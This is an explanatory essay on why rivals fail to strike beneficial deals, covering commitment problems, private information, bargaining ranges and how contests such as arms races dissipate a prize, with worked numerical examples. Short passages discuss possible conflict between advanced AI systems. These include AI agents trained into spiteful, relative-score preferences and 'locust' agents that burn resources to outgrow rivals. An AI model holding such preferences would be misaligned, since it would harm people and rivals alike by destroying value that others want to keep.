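# Commitment and trust failure between rivals: why deals fail and how competition can consume what is at stake

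## What does it mean for rivals to be unable to trust one another's commitments?

Rivals have a commitment problem when a deal that would leave them all better off fails because at least one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. Political scientists use the idea to explain wars, economists use it to explain bargains that never close, and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it to ask how powerful AI systems might deal with each other. The rivals can be states, firms, AI systems or civilisations. Here, "faction" means any actor that bargains or competes as a unit.

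Two equally strong factions both want a resource worth 100 to either of them. They could split it and have 50 each. Instead, each spends 30 on weapons, or on getting there faster if the first to arrive takes everything. Since both have spent the same amount, their chances are still even, and each can expect 50 minus the 30 it spent, or 20. The rivalry has used up the other 60 without giving either faction an advantage.

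The example illustrates most of the basic terms. The surplus is how much more the parties get in total by agreeing than by not agreeing. Here it is 60, because they get 100 under the split and 40 under the arms race. A contest is a competition in which each party spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize, or its share of the prize, and cannot recover that spending even if it wins. Dissipation is the share of the prize's value that the competition uses up, here 60 per cent. If each faction had spent 50, dissipation would have been full, because together they would have spent 100 on a prize worth 100.

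The path from a possible split to a costly race has three steps:

1. Neither faction can prove to the other what it is, what it wants or what it will do, and neither can predict the other well enough to rely on the prediction.
2. Neither therefore believes the other's promise to hold back.
3. Each therefore spends on competing, since a faction that held back alone would lose the resource to one that did not.

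Rivals may be unable to prove their private information or their future conduct, and either problem can exist without the other. Private information is what a party knows about itself that its rivals do not, such as its strength, costs and aims. Future conduct is a separate problem because A could let B's inspectors into every arsenal and still be unable to show what A's next government will do with the weapons. Prediction belongs in the same step because B would not need A's word if it could confidently forecast A's behaviour.

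### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists' simplest model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners whom the police question separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. In the version for two rival factions, A and B, each chooses once between restraint ("cooperating") and arming ("defecting"), without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

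| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 2 by restraining and 3 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by arming. Arming is better for A by 1 in both cases, and the table is symmetrical, so the same holds for B. Both therefore arm and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both restrained.

Mutual arming is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either faction could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by arming alone. As this game shows, an equilibrium need not be good for anyone in it.

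If the factions talk first and each promises restraint, the payoffs in the table don't change. If B doubts A's promise, B arms, because arming yields 1 and restraint yields 0. If B fully believes the promise, B still arms, because arming then yields 3 and restraint yields 2. Suspicion is therefore only part of the problem, because a faction has just as much reason to cheat when it trusts its rival as when it doesn't.

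A promise starts to matter when something changes the payoffs or ties the two choices together. Suppose an outside body fines any faction that arms, reducing its payoff by 2. Arming now yields 1 against a rival that restrains itself and −1 against one that arms, while restraint still yields 2 and 0, so restraint is better either way. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect. The fine is a commitment device, meaning something that makes a promise or threat credible by removing or penalising the option to break it. Alternatively, without a fine, A might make a conditional commitment, a binding promise to restrain itself if B is also bound to do so, and to arm otherwise. B would accept, because accepting yields 2 and refusing yields at most 1. But B has to be able to check that A is bound by its promise, which brings back the problem of proof.

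So a promise is credible when the other party can see that whoever made it will have no reason, or no power, to break it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling analysed a game with the same structure as the one in the table, but without the story about prisoners. He noted that both parties must be able to make enforceable promises if they act at the same time, but if they act in turn, only the second needs to be able to.

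Schelling describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his victim go. The victim would gladly promise silence and may mean it, but both know that the victim will have every reason to talk once free, so the kidnapper can't rely on the promise. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other. The same reasoning explains why the legal "right to be sued" is valuable to a company. A firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract.

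Some promises fail because no one can see whether the other side kept them. A voter who sells his vote in a secret ballot cannot show how he voted. If a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", its partner cannot measure whether it has done so. The parties may then have to base the deal on something visible that is only loosely connected with what they care about, as when a briber makes payment depend on the election result.

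Repetition is the most common solution. If the two factions in the table meet repeatedly, one that arms while the other holds back gains 1 today (3 instead of 2). If its rival then arms in every later round, the cheat loses 1 in each of them (1 instead of 2). Restraint is therefore the better choice if the chance of a further round is always above one half. Schelling recommended splitting a large exchange into small instalments for much the same reason. Two donors who have each agreed to give a million dollars if the other does can give it a little at a time, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. Repetition cannot help in a race that one side can win for good, because there are no later rounds, and such a race may also be impossible to divide.

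### How the idea developed

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that the problem is a lack of assurance. He wrote that war consists less in fighting than in a known disposition to fight, and that it lasts as long as there is "no assurance to the contrary". In the chapter *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, he added that covenants people do not perform are "but Empty words". His remedy was a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe.

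Rival states have no power above them to enforce agreements, and Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, asked how agreements can work without one and without good faith. He noted that the ancients exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass to show that the wine was safe, and exchanged spies so that each side would get authentic information. He also remarked that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, so who can commit, and how, is a question of institutions and evidence more than of logic. He did not think that binding oneself always serves peace, because a party that can tie its own hands can use that power to extort, and two parties that commit at the same time to incompatible demands end in deadlock.

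In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that because war is costly, both sides should prefer some settlement to fighting, and that the lack of a world government does not by itself explain why they fail to reach a settlement. He traced the failure mainly to private information that states have reason to misrepresent, and to commitment problems. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled colonists spreading between stars without enforcement, where whoever reaches a star first keeps it.

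Work on conflict between AI systems builds on Fearon. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broadly human-level abilities or better), Jesse Clifton keeps Fearon's two main causes and gives miscoordination equal weight. By miscoordination he means that parties can miss an achievable peaceful outcome, for instance because each has committed in advance to demands that the other has ruled out. Clifton also sees some reason for optimism because AGIs might let rivals inspect copies of them, though he doubts that this option would always be available in time.

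### Conflicts with a different cause

Some struggles that look like trust failures are not. One can test for this by imagining a perfectly reliable enforcer and asking whether there is any deal that every party would then sign. If there is, the parties are losing something they all wanted to keep. If no such deal exists, better proof and firmer promises will not help.

The plainest case of this second sort is a party that wants to fight. Fearon's puzzle about costly war explicitly excludes states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Clifton describes the pure form as spite, where an agent acts as though its goal were to minimise another agent's payoff. He thinks pure spite is unlikely but treats it as the end of a scale, which the payoffs above can illustrate. Suppose that A subtracts B's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 2 − 2 = 0 to A and mutual arming is worth 1 − 1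 = 0, so A gains nothing by moving from one to the other. If A subtracts only half of B's payoff, mutual restraint is worth 1 and mutual arming 0.5, so A still gains from restraint, but half as much as it would without spite. Mild spite thus leaves room for a deal but makes it easier for the other causes of failure to prevent one. Clifton warns that AI training could produce such preferences by accident if developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents.

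A faction can also lose because of what it values. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this from negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would. His examples are arms races and a rush to colonise the universe that burns resources all the colonists would rather have kept. Everyone would prefer to slow down, so credible and stable commitments would solve the problem, and he is optimistic that better technology will make many such commitments possible.

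Carlsmith's other category consists of failures of what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. This assumption holds that agents with good values have no inherent handicap, because they can copy their rivals' strategies and differ only in what they do with the resources they win. A being that wants happy people and a being that wants paperclips would gather resources in the same way. Carlsmith's counterexample is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who had a use for the galaxy would refuse, and so would fall behind. No treaty can help, because the locust does not regard the burning as a loss. A faction may be handicapped in similar but more ordinary ways if it refuses to lie, has frail humans to protect, or stops to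 reflect while its rivals press on.

Carlsmith admits that the locust example is somewhat rigged, since he picked the one value system that wants what others hope to avoid. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Negative-sum competition calls for better ways to make commitments, while the remedy he considers for locusts is to stop such values from arising or gaining power, which might take a degree of control he finds frightening. Real rivalries can involve both problems. Hanson's colonists lack enforceable property rights, which is a failure of commitment. But in his model, selection also fills the frontier with whichever colonists travel fastest, and a pact among the slower ones wouldn't prevent that.

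### The two claims at issue

According to the three-step account, factions miss deals because they cannot verify each other's commitments. One might also infer that the competition that follows can use up the full value of what they compete for. That claim about the size of the loss needs separate evidence, because rivals might distrust each other completely and still waste little.

People and states regularly strike bargains on imperfect evidence, with the help of courts, hostages, reputations and instalments. This complicates the claim that deals fail because rivals cannot trust one another's commitments. The dispute is over how much verification a deal needs and whether the factions with the most at stake can supply it.

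The prisoner's dilemma gives only limited support to the claim about size, because the same incentives can produce very different losses. In the table, mutual arming leaves the factions with 2 units out of a possible 4, a loss of half the value. Their incentives would be the same if the payoff of 1 each for mutual arming were any other number between 0 and 2. They would lose 5 per cent of what they could have had at a payoff of 1.9 each, and 95 per cent at 0.1. Below 0 the incentives change, because a faction facing an armed rival would do better to give way than to arm. Participants in a contest that consumes everything at stake therefore have a reason to drop out, unless giving way would be even worse, as it is for a faction that expects its rival to destroy it.

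## Why do rivals fail to reach a deal that would leave both better off?

Fearon argued that war is costly and that some settlement would suit both sides better. If he is right, an explanation of war between rational states must show what kept them from that settlement. Showing that each side thought the war worth its risks is not enough, because both may still have preferred a deal.

### The bargaining range

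Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the prize. A can therefore expect p − cA from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − cB.

Let x be A's share under a deal, which leaves 1 − x for B. A prefers the deal to war if x is more than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently, if x is less than p + cB. So both prefer a deal to war when A's share is between p − cA and p + cB. This is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war.

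In Fearon's example, two parties can split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for it with even chances. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each ($50 minus $20), so both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Unequal rivals also have a range of acceptable deals, though the weaker one may be unhappy with the terms. If A has a 90% chance of winning and war would lose each side the equivalent of a tenth of the prize, A's share can range from 80% to 100%, leaving B with at most a fifth.

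Fearon's result requires three assumptions. There is one true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently. Neither side prefers a gamble to a sure thing of the same average value. The prize is divisible.

### When a faction's costs are private

Suppose both factions know that each has an even chance of winning a war (p = 0.5) and that war would cost A 0.1. War would cost B either 0.05 or 0.4, and only B knows which. A proposes a share for itself, and B either accepts or fights.

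A low-cost B expects 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 from war, so it will let A have up to 0.55. A high-cost B expects 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so it will let A have up to 0.9. If B is indifferent between the deal and war, it accepts the deal. A therefore has two sensible demands, 0.55 and 0.9. A low-cost B will fight over any demand above 0.55, so if A asks for more than that, it should ask for 0.9, the most a high-cost B will accept.

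| A's demand | If B's cost is 0.05 | If B's cost is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.55** | B accepts, A gets 0.55 | B accepts, A gets 0.55 |
| **0.9** | B fights, A expects 0.4 | B accepts, A gets 0.9 |

Suppose A believes B is the high-cost type with probability q. The larger demand then gives A an expected 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.5q, which exceeds the 0.55 it can get safely when q is above 0.3. If A thinks the two types are equally likely, it expects 0.65 from the larger demand, so it makes that demand despite an even chance of war. A has made no mistake, but war would leave both sides worse off than an even split, because A would get 0.4 and B 0.45 instead of 0.5 each.

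Couldn't B just tell A what its costs are? Suppose A believed a claim of low cost and cut its demand to 0.55. A high-cost B would then make the same claim, because it would keep 0.45 instead of 0.1. Both types would say the same thing, so A would learn nothing. Fearon proved a general version of this: when announcements cost nothing, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays where it was. (The proof leaves aside cases in which A picks its demand at random.)

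An announcement informs A only if a bluffer would be unwilling to copy it. States try to meet this condition by mobilising troops, signing alliances or staking their leaders' reputations at home. Fearon argues that the actions that best separate resolved states from bluffers often create a real risk of war, because bluffers fear that risk more. In the example above, a low-cost B would not give up anything to send a signal, because convincing A would get it 0.45 in peace, exactly what it expects from war.

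Fearon found the pattern in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Jagow, had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Rivals find it even harder to share private information about their strength. Before war broke out in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's assurances about the quality of its troops, and revealing how it planned to win would have reduced Japan's chances.

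### Bargains that no procedure can rescue

A mediator could have prevented every war in the worked example by proposing an even split, which A and both types of B prefer to war. War occurs in the example because A chooses the offer and B can only accept or reject it. So one might hope that well-designed procedures would solve the problem of private information in general.

Rivals can miss a deal that would leave both better off because neither can prove what the deal is worth to it, and each will misstate that value if it gains by doing so. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this for a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it, each free to walk away. If their possible values overlap, so that neither can be sure there is anything to gain from a sale, no procedure leads to a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider puts in money.

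The price depends on what the parties report, so the buyer gains by understating its value and the seller gains by overstating its own. Charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value would remove both temptations. But if the object is worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.6 to the seller, the buyer pays 0.6, the seller receives 0.8, and a third party has to supply the missing 0.2. Entry fees could cover the gap on average, but then some buyers and sellers would do better not to take part.

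How much value this destroys depends on the case. In the standard case, the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both submit sealed offers, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, the buyer bids two-thirds of v plus 1/12, and the seller asks two-thirds of c plus 1/4. The bid reaches the asking price only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If the buyer's value is 0.6 and the seller's is 0.5, the buyer bids about 0.48, the seller asks about 0.58, and they miss a sale that would have gained them 0.1 together.

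Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure yields higher expected gains in this case. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be 1/6. This procedure yields 9/64, or about 84 per cent of that. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales fail, but only about 16 per cent of the potential gain is lost, because the sales that fail are the ones with the least to gain.

Bargainers can sometimes overcome the problem the theorem identifies. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists results in which trade becomes nearly efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. It also lists one in which two traders succeed because the expected gains are large and a third party with no private information can cover a shortfall. Two rivals bargaining alone have neither a large market nor such a third party. But rivals in Fearon's model know that some deal beats war, so the theorem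 does not apply to them directly. Fearon cited it for the more modest suggestion that private information does more harm when the bargaining range is narrow.

### When nobody has anything to hide

Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that the parties would keep any contract they signed, so private information can prevent a deal even under perfect enforcement. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell studied the opposite case by removing all private information from his models and asking why rivals might still fight.

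Suppose A and B share something that yields a benefit of 1 this year and 1 next year. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole benefit from then on. A would win with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.3 next year, because B is growing stronger. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Both sides know all these numbers.

If A fights this year, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and B expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. To keep the peace, B has to offer A at least 1.5 over the two years. B can hand over all of this year's benefit, which is worth 1. But next year A could expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a war, so if B sets the terms, it will leave A just 0.2, for a total of 1.2. Even if A could set next year's terms, B would refuse anything below the 0.6 it could expect from fighting (0.7 − 0.1), so A would get at most 1.4 in total. Both totals are less than the 1.5 A expects from fighting this year, so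 A attacks now.

Both would have preferred a binding split to war. If A got 1.6 in all and B got 0.4, each would be 0.1 better off than under war, and any other total for A between 1.5 and 1.7 would also leave both better off. But to reach 1.6, A would have to receive 0.6 of next year's benefit, leaving B with 0.4. B could expect 0.6 from a war next year, so it would break the agreement.

Powell's general condition is that war follows when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than the surplus from peace, so growth is dangerous when it is both large and fast. B can secure 0.3 this year and 0.6 next year, a rise of 0.3. The surplus is only 0.2, which is the total of 2 minus the 1.5 that A and the 0.3 that B expect from war now. If A's chance of winning had fallen only to 0.7, B would have had to leave A 0.6 next year even if B set the terms. A would then have had 1.6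 from peace, more than the 1.5 it expected from war, and no reason to attack.

A already knows all the facts, so more transparency would not prevent this war. The obstacle is a choice that B has not yet made, so something has to change B's future options. An outside guarantor could do this, or B could give away part of its coming strength. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving up some strength if doing so avoids an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

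The declining faction fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Fearon stresses that it need not expect its rival ever to attack. In 1914, Austrian and German leaders worried about what a stronger Russia would demand in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise moderation, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

Powell argues partly from history that private information is not enough to explain war. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. The fighters were probably not still discovering each other's strength after so long. He also argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had come to understand Hitler's aims and was unwilling to satisfy them, although he grants that Hitler's doubts about British resolve affected the timing. Leventoğlu and Slantchev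 (2007) raise a difficulty for this view. If an inability to commit starts a war, it is unclear how fighting could resolve the problem without destroying one side, and most wars end before that happens.

### Other ways to lose the future

The same mechanism can operate without economic growth. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.35 if B does, and that war costs each side 0.1 of the prize. A can expect 0.55 from striking first, so it will keep the peace only for at least that share, and so will B. The two shares add up to more than the prize. Each would still prefer an even split to a war, but neither can trust the other not to strike first. Powell treats this as a sudden shift in power, because a faction that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause a war by themselves.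 More plausibly, they narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make other obstacles worse.

Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some small islands from Finland to protect Leningrad, and the Finns refused partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. Fearon later showed that a side can rationally make a series of concessions if each one changes the military balance only slightly. The risk of war comes from a single concession that changes the balance sharply, such as a mountain pass or a river line. Powell calculated how large that change must be to make war certain when fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If that fraction is a fifth and the conceding side sets the terms, the concession must move the odds of victory by at least a quarter.

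Powell describes another mechanism: even without a shift in power, peace can be expensive if each side has to stay armed to deter the other. Suppose the two together spend a fifth of their resources on arms every year, and a war would permanently destroy less than a fifth. If both are patient enough, at least one prefers to attack, because winning would let it stop paying for defence. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the unending cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

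### Indivisible prizes and crossed expectations

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to share. Fearon accepted indivisibility as a possible cause of war but thought it rare in practice, because rivals can add money or concessions on other matters to the deal. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done with construction contracts.

Powell extended the argument about drawing lots. If war would give A the throne with probability p, the rivals can instead hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the cost of fighting. A then expects p instead of p − cA, where cA is A's cost of fighting, and B gains in the same way. This works even for factions that enjoy gambling, so two of Fearon's three assumptions are unnecessary. But the loser of the lottery still has its army and will accept the result only if it has committed itself to doing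 so. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem.

Rivals can fail to coordinate on a deal even if neither hides its strength or breaks a promise. Suppose they are again dividing Fearon's $100, war is worth $30 to each, and each must decide whether to insist on $60 or be flexible without seeing the other's choice. If both are flexible, they split the money evenly. If only one insists, it gets $60 and the other gets $40. If both insist, they fight. A party that thinks its rival will be flexible with probability q expects 30 + 30q dollars from insisting and 40 + 10q from being flexible, so it insists whenever q is above one half. If both parties think q is above one half, both insist, and each gets $30 from war instead of the $50 it would have received from an even split.

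Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states able to talk would stumble like this, whereas Clifton ranks such clashes beside Fearon's own two causes.

### Is the list complete?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni make a stronger claim than Fearon does. They argue that, apart from "a few implausible edge cases", parties that maximise expected utility end up with an outcome they all like less than some alternative only because of private information, an inability to commit or miscoordination.

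The argument starts from a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues about rivals who know everything about one another. If such rivals can make conditional commitments and draw lots together, any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone can be an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the rivals must lack the means to commit or to draw lots. If they do not know everything, they must also be unable or unwilling to reveal what they know, even on condition that the other side binds itself in return. Otherwise, a good equilibrium exists and the rivals miss it, perhaps because they settle into a worse one or misjudge each other's choices. In the main edge case, one refuses to cooperate because it suspects that its rival punishes cooperators.

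Other lists of causes fit within this one. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) counts the cost of peace as a separate cause, alongside private information, shifting commitment problems and coordination failures. But Powell treats that cost as a commitment problem, because rivals who could bind themselves to disarm would not have to bear it.

Governments that do not act as a unit are a harder case for the list. In another of Powell's models, a ruling group decides whether to go to war and keeps most of what the state holds. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent while in office and 10 per cent if it loses office. Its chance of staying in office is 50 per cent under peace and 90 per cent after a victory. The state would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If the state acted as a unit, both it and its rival would prefer any split that gave the state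 between 0.48 and 0.68 of the prize to war. But the ruling group does better by fighting unless the state gets at least 0.79, which is more than the rival would concede, so there is no deal. The list still covers this war, but only if the groups inside the state count as parties. The opposition would have to promise the rulers a share after they lost office, and it cannot bind itself to do so.

The real gap in Fearon's account concerns beliefs. Suppose the two parties in his $100 example show each other all their files and can make any promise binding, but each still puts its own chance of victory at 90 per cent. Each then expects war to be worth $70 ($90 minus the $20 cost of fighting), and no division of $100 gives both that much. They will fight even though neither has misjudged what the other will do, and each spends $20 that it could have saved by agreeing to the same result without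 a war.

Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in defining rationality so that fully rational parties with the same information must reach the same estimate, so any disagreement between them comes from private information. Clifton et al. define rationality only as maximising subjective expected utility, which allows two parties to start from different beliefs and continue to disagree. The theorem they rely on does not rule this out, because it concerns games in which everyone agrees on the odds. Their list of reasons why deals fail is complete only if one adds Harsanyi's condition.

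This is plausibly more than a rare exception, at least among human leaders. If leaders often disagreed about who would win because each side hid its strength, a rival's refusal to back down should make them less confident of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of this happening in any international crisis, though leaders very often revised their view of how willing the other side was to fight. He concluded that limits on reasoning may explain more disagreements about relative power than military secrets do. Rivals who disagree for this reason would gain little from inspecting each other's arsenals, because they would draw different conclusions from the same facts.

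## How much of a prize can competition for it consume?

When rivals fail to make a deal, their loss depends on the contest they enter instead. In the opening example, two factions each spent 30 on a prize worth 100, but we didn't explain why they would spend 30 rather than 3 or 50. Economists have modelled such contests for decades, at first to measure the waste in political lobbying. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, in *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests*, trace the strongest claim about this waste to Richard Posner, who proposed in 1975 that competition for a monopoly wastes as much as the monopoly is worth. Whether rivals spend the full value of a prize depends on how many they are, how equal they are and how strongly spending decides the result.

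### Tullock's contest

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock (1980). Each of n rivals spends some amount on a prize worth V, and nobody gets the spending back. If faction i spends xᵢ, its chance of winning is

xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ).

The exponent r measures how decisive spending is. At r = 1 the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of spending buys one ticket, so a faction that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two times in three. At r = 2 the same faction wins four times in five.

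Suppose n equal rivals each spend x competing for a prize worth V, so that each wins with probability p = 1/n. If one of them raises its spending by 1 per cent, it pays x/100 more, and its chance of winning rises by about r × p(1 − p)/100. It has no reason to change its spending when the extra cost equals the extra expected winnings, which happens at x = r × p(1 − p) × V, or r(n − 1)V/n². Together, the n rivals then spend r(n − 1)/n of the prize.

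With r = 1 and a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each. Together they spend half the prize, and each has an expected gain of 50 − 25 = 25. Ten rivals spend 9 each, which adds up to 90 per cent of the prize, and each has an expected gain of 1. With r = 2, two rivals spend 50 each, which consumes the whole prize and leaves each with an expected gain of zero.

The formula holds only while r is at most n/(n − 1), as Ewerhart (2014) explains in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*. This limit is 2 for two rivals and about 1.1 for ten. For two rivals and r = 3, the formula gives 150 per cent, which is not an equilibrium because each faction would be spending 75 for an even chance of winning 100, and would do better to spend nothing. But if one faction spent nothing, its rival could win with a tiny sum, and the first would then have a reason to compete again. No fixed amounts are stable, so each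 faction has to choose its spending at random.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, proved that two rivals in equilibrium never together spend more than the prize on average, however decisive the contest. Each can avoid a loss by spending nothing, so their combined expected gain, which is the prize minus their average total spending, cannot be negative. When the decisiveness parameter r is above 2 and the rivals can choose any amount, there is an equilibrium in which their average total spending equals the prize.

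In a single contest, the two rivals together can still spend more than the prize is worth. In Ewerhart's numerical solution for r = 3, each rival spends about 60 per cent of the prize in 79 per cent of contests, and much less in the rest. Both therefore spend the high amount in about 63 per cent of contests, for a total of about 120 per cent of the prize.

### When the highest spender always wins

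As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender wins for certain and everyone pays. Suppose two rivals both value the prize at 100, and each picks an amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A rival that spends 40 wins 40 per cent of the time, so its expected gain is 40 − 40 = 0. Any other amount in the range also gives an expected gain of zero, so neither rival can do better than choosing at random. Each spends 50 on average, so together they dissipate the full value of the prize on average. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* reports that total spending exceeds the prize in 50 per cent of such contests between two rivals, and that this share falls to 44 per cent as the number of rivals grows.

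The result changes a great deal when the rivals value the prize unequally. Suppose A values it at 1 and B values it at 0.5. B will never spend more than 0.5, so A could spend slightly more than 0.5 and be certain of winning, for a gain of almost 0.5. *Strategy in Contests* (Konrad, 2007) shows that in equilibrium A gains 0.5 on average and B gains nothing on average. A spends a random amount between 0 and 0.5, averaging 0.25. B spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks from the same range, averaging 0.125. Their combined spending averages 0.375.

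Value is also lost because B wins a quarter of the time, although the prize is worth only half as much to B. This reduces the factions' combined value by another 0.125 on average, leaving them with 0.5 out of a possible 1.

In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) explained that few parties lobby for a given favour, and that they spend little relative to its value, because some parties value it more than others. Those who value it less are discouraged from competing, which gives the rest less reason to spend.

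### What it takes to burn the whole prize

Equal rivals reach full dissipation if spending is decisive enough. Free entry can have the same effect even when spending is not very decisive. With r = 1 and a prize of 100, each of two rivals expects to gain 25, each of five expects 4, and each of ten expects 1. If entry costs almost nothing, newcomers keep arriving until almost no gain remains. Cornes and Hartley (2001) found that total spending approaches the value of the prize in large contests even when the contestants differ, provided there is a limit on how much the first unit of effort can achieve.

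Rivals who want to finish ahead of each other can also spend as much as the prize is worth, even if there are only two of them and r = 1. Each unit that A spends lowers B's payoff too, which gives A another reason to spend it. *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026) shows that n rivals who maximise their payoff relative to the others spend V/n each on a prize worth V, so their total spending always equals the prize. Two such rivals spend 50 each on a prize of 100, twice what they would spend if each cared only about its own gain.

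Mistaken beliefs can push contestants' average total spending above the value of the prize. In the model in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025), this can happen when contestants overestimate the effect of their own effort. Overconfidence also draws in more entrants. But when it is already high relative to the number of players, a further increase makes each of them spend less.

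Budget limits, secure property rights and risk aversion can all reduce the waste. If two equal rivals in an all-pay auction for 100 have budgets of only 20 each, each spends 20, and together they use up 40 per cent of the prize. If courts securely protect 80 of the 100, two rivals with r = 1 compete for the remaining 20 and spend 10 between them. Risk aversion usually lowers spending, because a contestant gives up money for certain in return for a chance of winning. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) cites several experiments that support this and a theoretical counterexample.

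Spending may also produce something useful. If two firms together spend 50 on a patent race and half of that buys research that is worth what it cost to others who can use it, the waste is 25.

In practice, lobbyists often spend far less than the favours they seek are worth, a puzzle that economists call the Tullock paradox. Alex Dickson and colleagues suggest that diminishing marginal utility explains it. As a prize grows, each addition matters less to the recipient, so spending does not keep pace with the size of the prize. On their account, small prizes can attract more spending than they are worth, while large ones attract less.

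### Spending, destruction and transfers

Suppose two states fight over a port worth 100. Each spends 20 on weapons, the shelling destroys 30 of the port's value, and the winner takes 10 from the loser's treasury. The total loss is 70, made up of 40 in spending and 30 in destruction. The 10 from the treasury is a transfer, so it doesn't count toward the loss.

Bribes are also transfers, because an official who takes 20 for a licence still has the 20. But they can cause waste elsewhere if, for example, ten people spend money and years of effort competing to become the official who collects them.

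The result that average spending never exceeds the prize leaves out destruction, some of which may fall on people who never chose to compete. It also assumes that a faction can drop out without loss. Suppose the loser of an all-pay auction for a prize of 100 also has 50 of its existing wealth destroyed, even if it spent nothing. The difference between winning and losing is now 150, and two equal rivals will together spend 150 on average if they have the means. Each can expect to end up 50 worse off than if the prize had never existed. Competition can therefore consume more than the whole prize when rivals cannot safely withdraw.

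### When arming shrinks the prize

In these models the prize has a fixed size and the contestants pay for the contest from other funds. But factions that arm often have to take workers and materials out of production, which shrinks the output they are fighting over. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas studied this choice between producing and arming.

In a simple version, two factions, A and B, have 50 units of resources each. Each unit can become one unit of goods or one unit of arms, and the factions divide the goods in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, each puts 25 units into arms, so together they produce 50 units of goods instead of 100, and each gets 25. If A turned one more unit into arms, its share would rise by about one percentage point, which is worth about 0.5 units of goods. But output would fall by one unit, and A would have received half of it, so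 the gain and the loss cancel out.

If each faction's share is proportional to its arms raised to the power r, as in Tullock's contest, two equal rivals each devote r/(1 + r) of their resources to arms, which is half at r = 1 and three-quarters at r = 3. With ten equal factions and r = 1, the fraction is 90 per cent. It never reaches 100 per cent, because as output approaches zero there is almost nothing left to seize. This matters for any contest in which rivals use up the prize while fighting for it, including one between civilisations that burn galaxies to win them.

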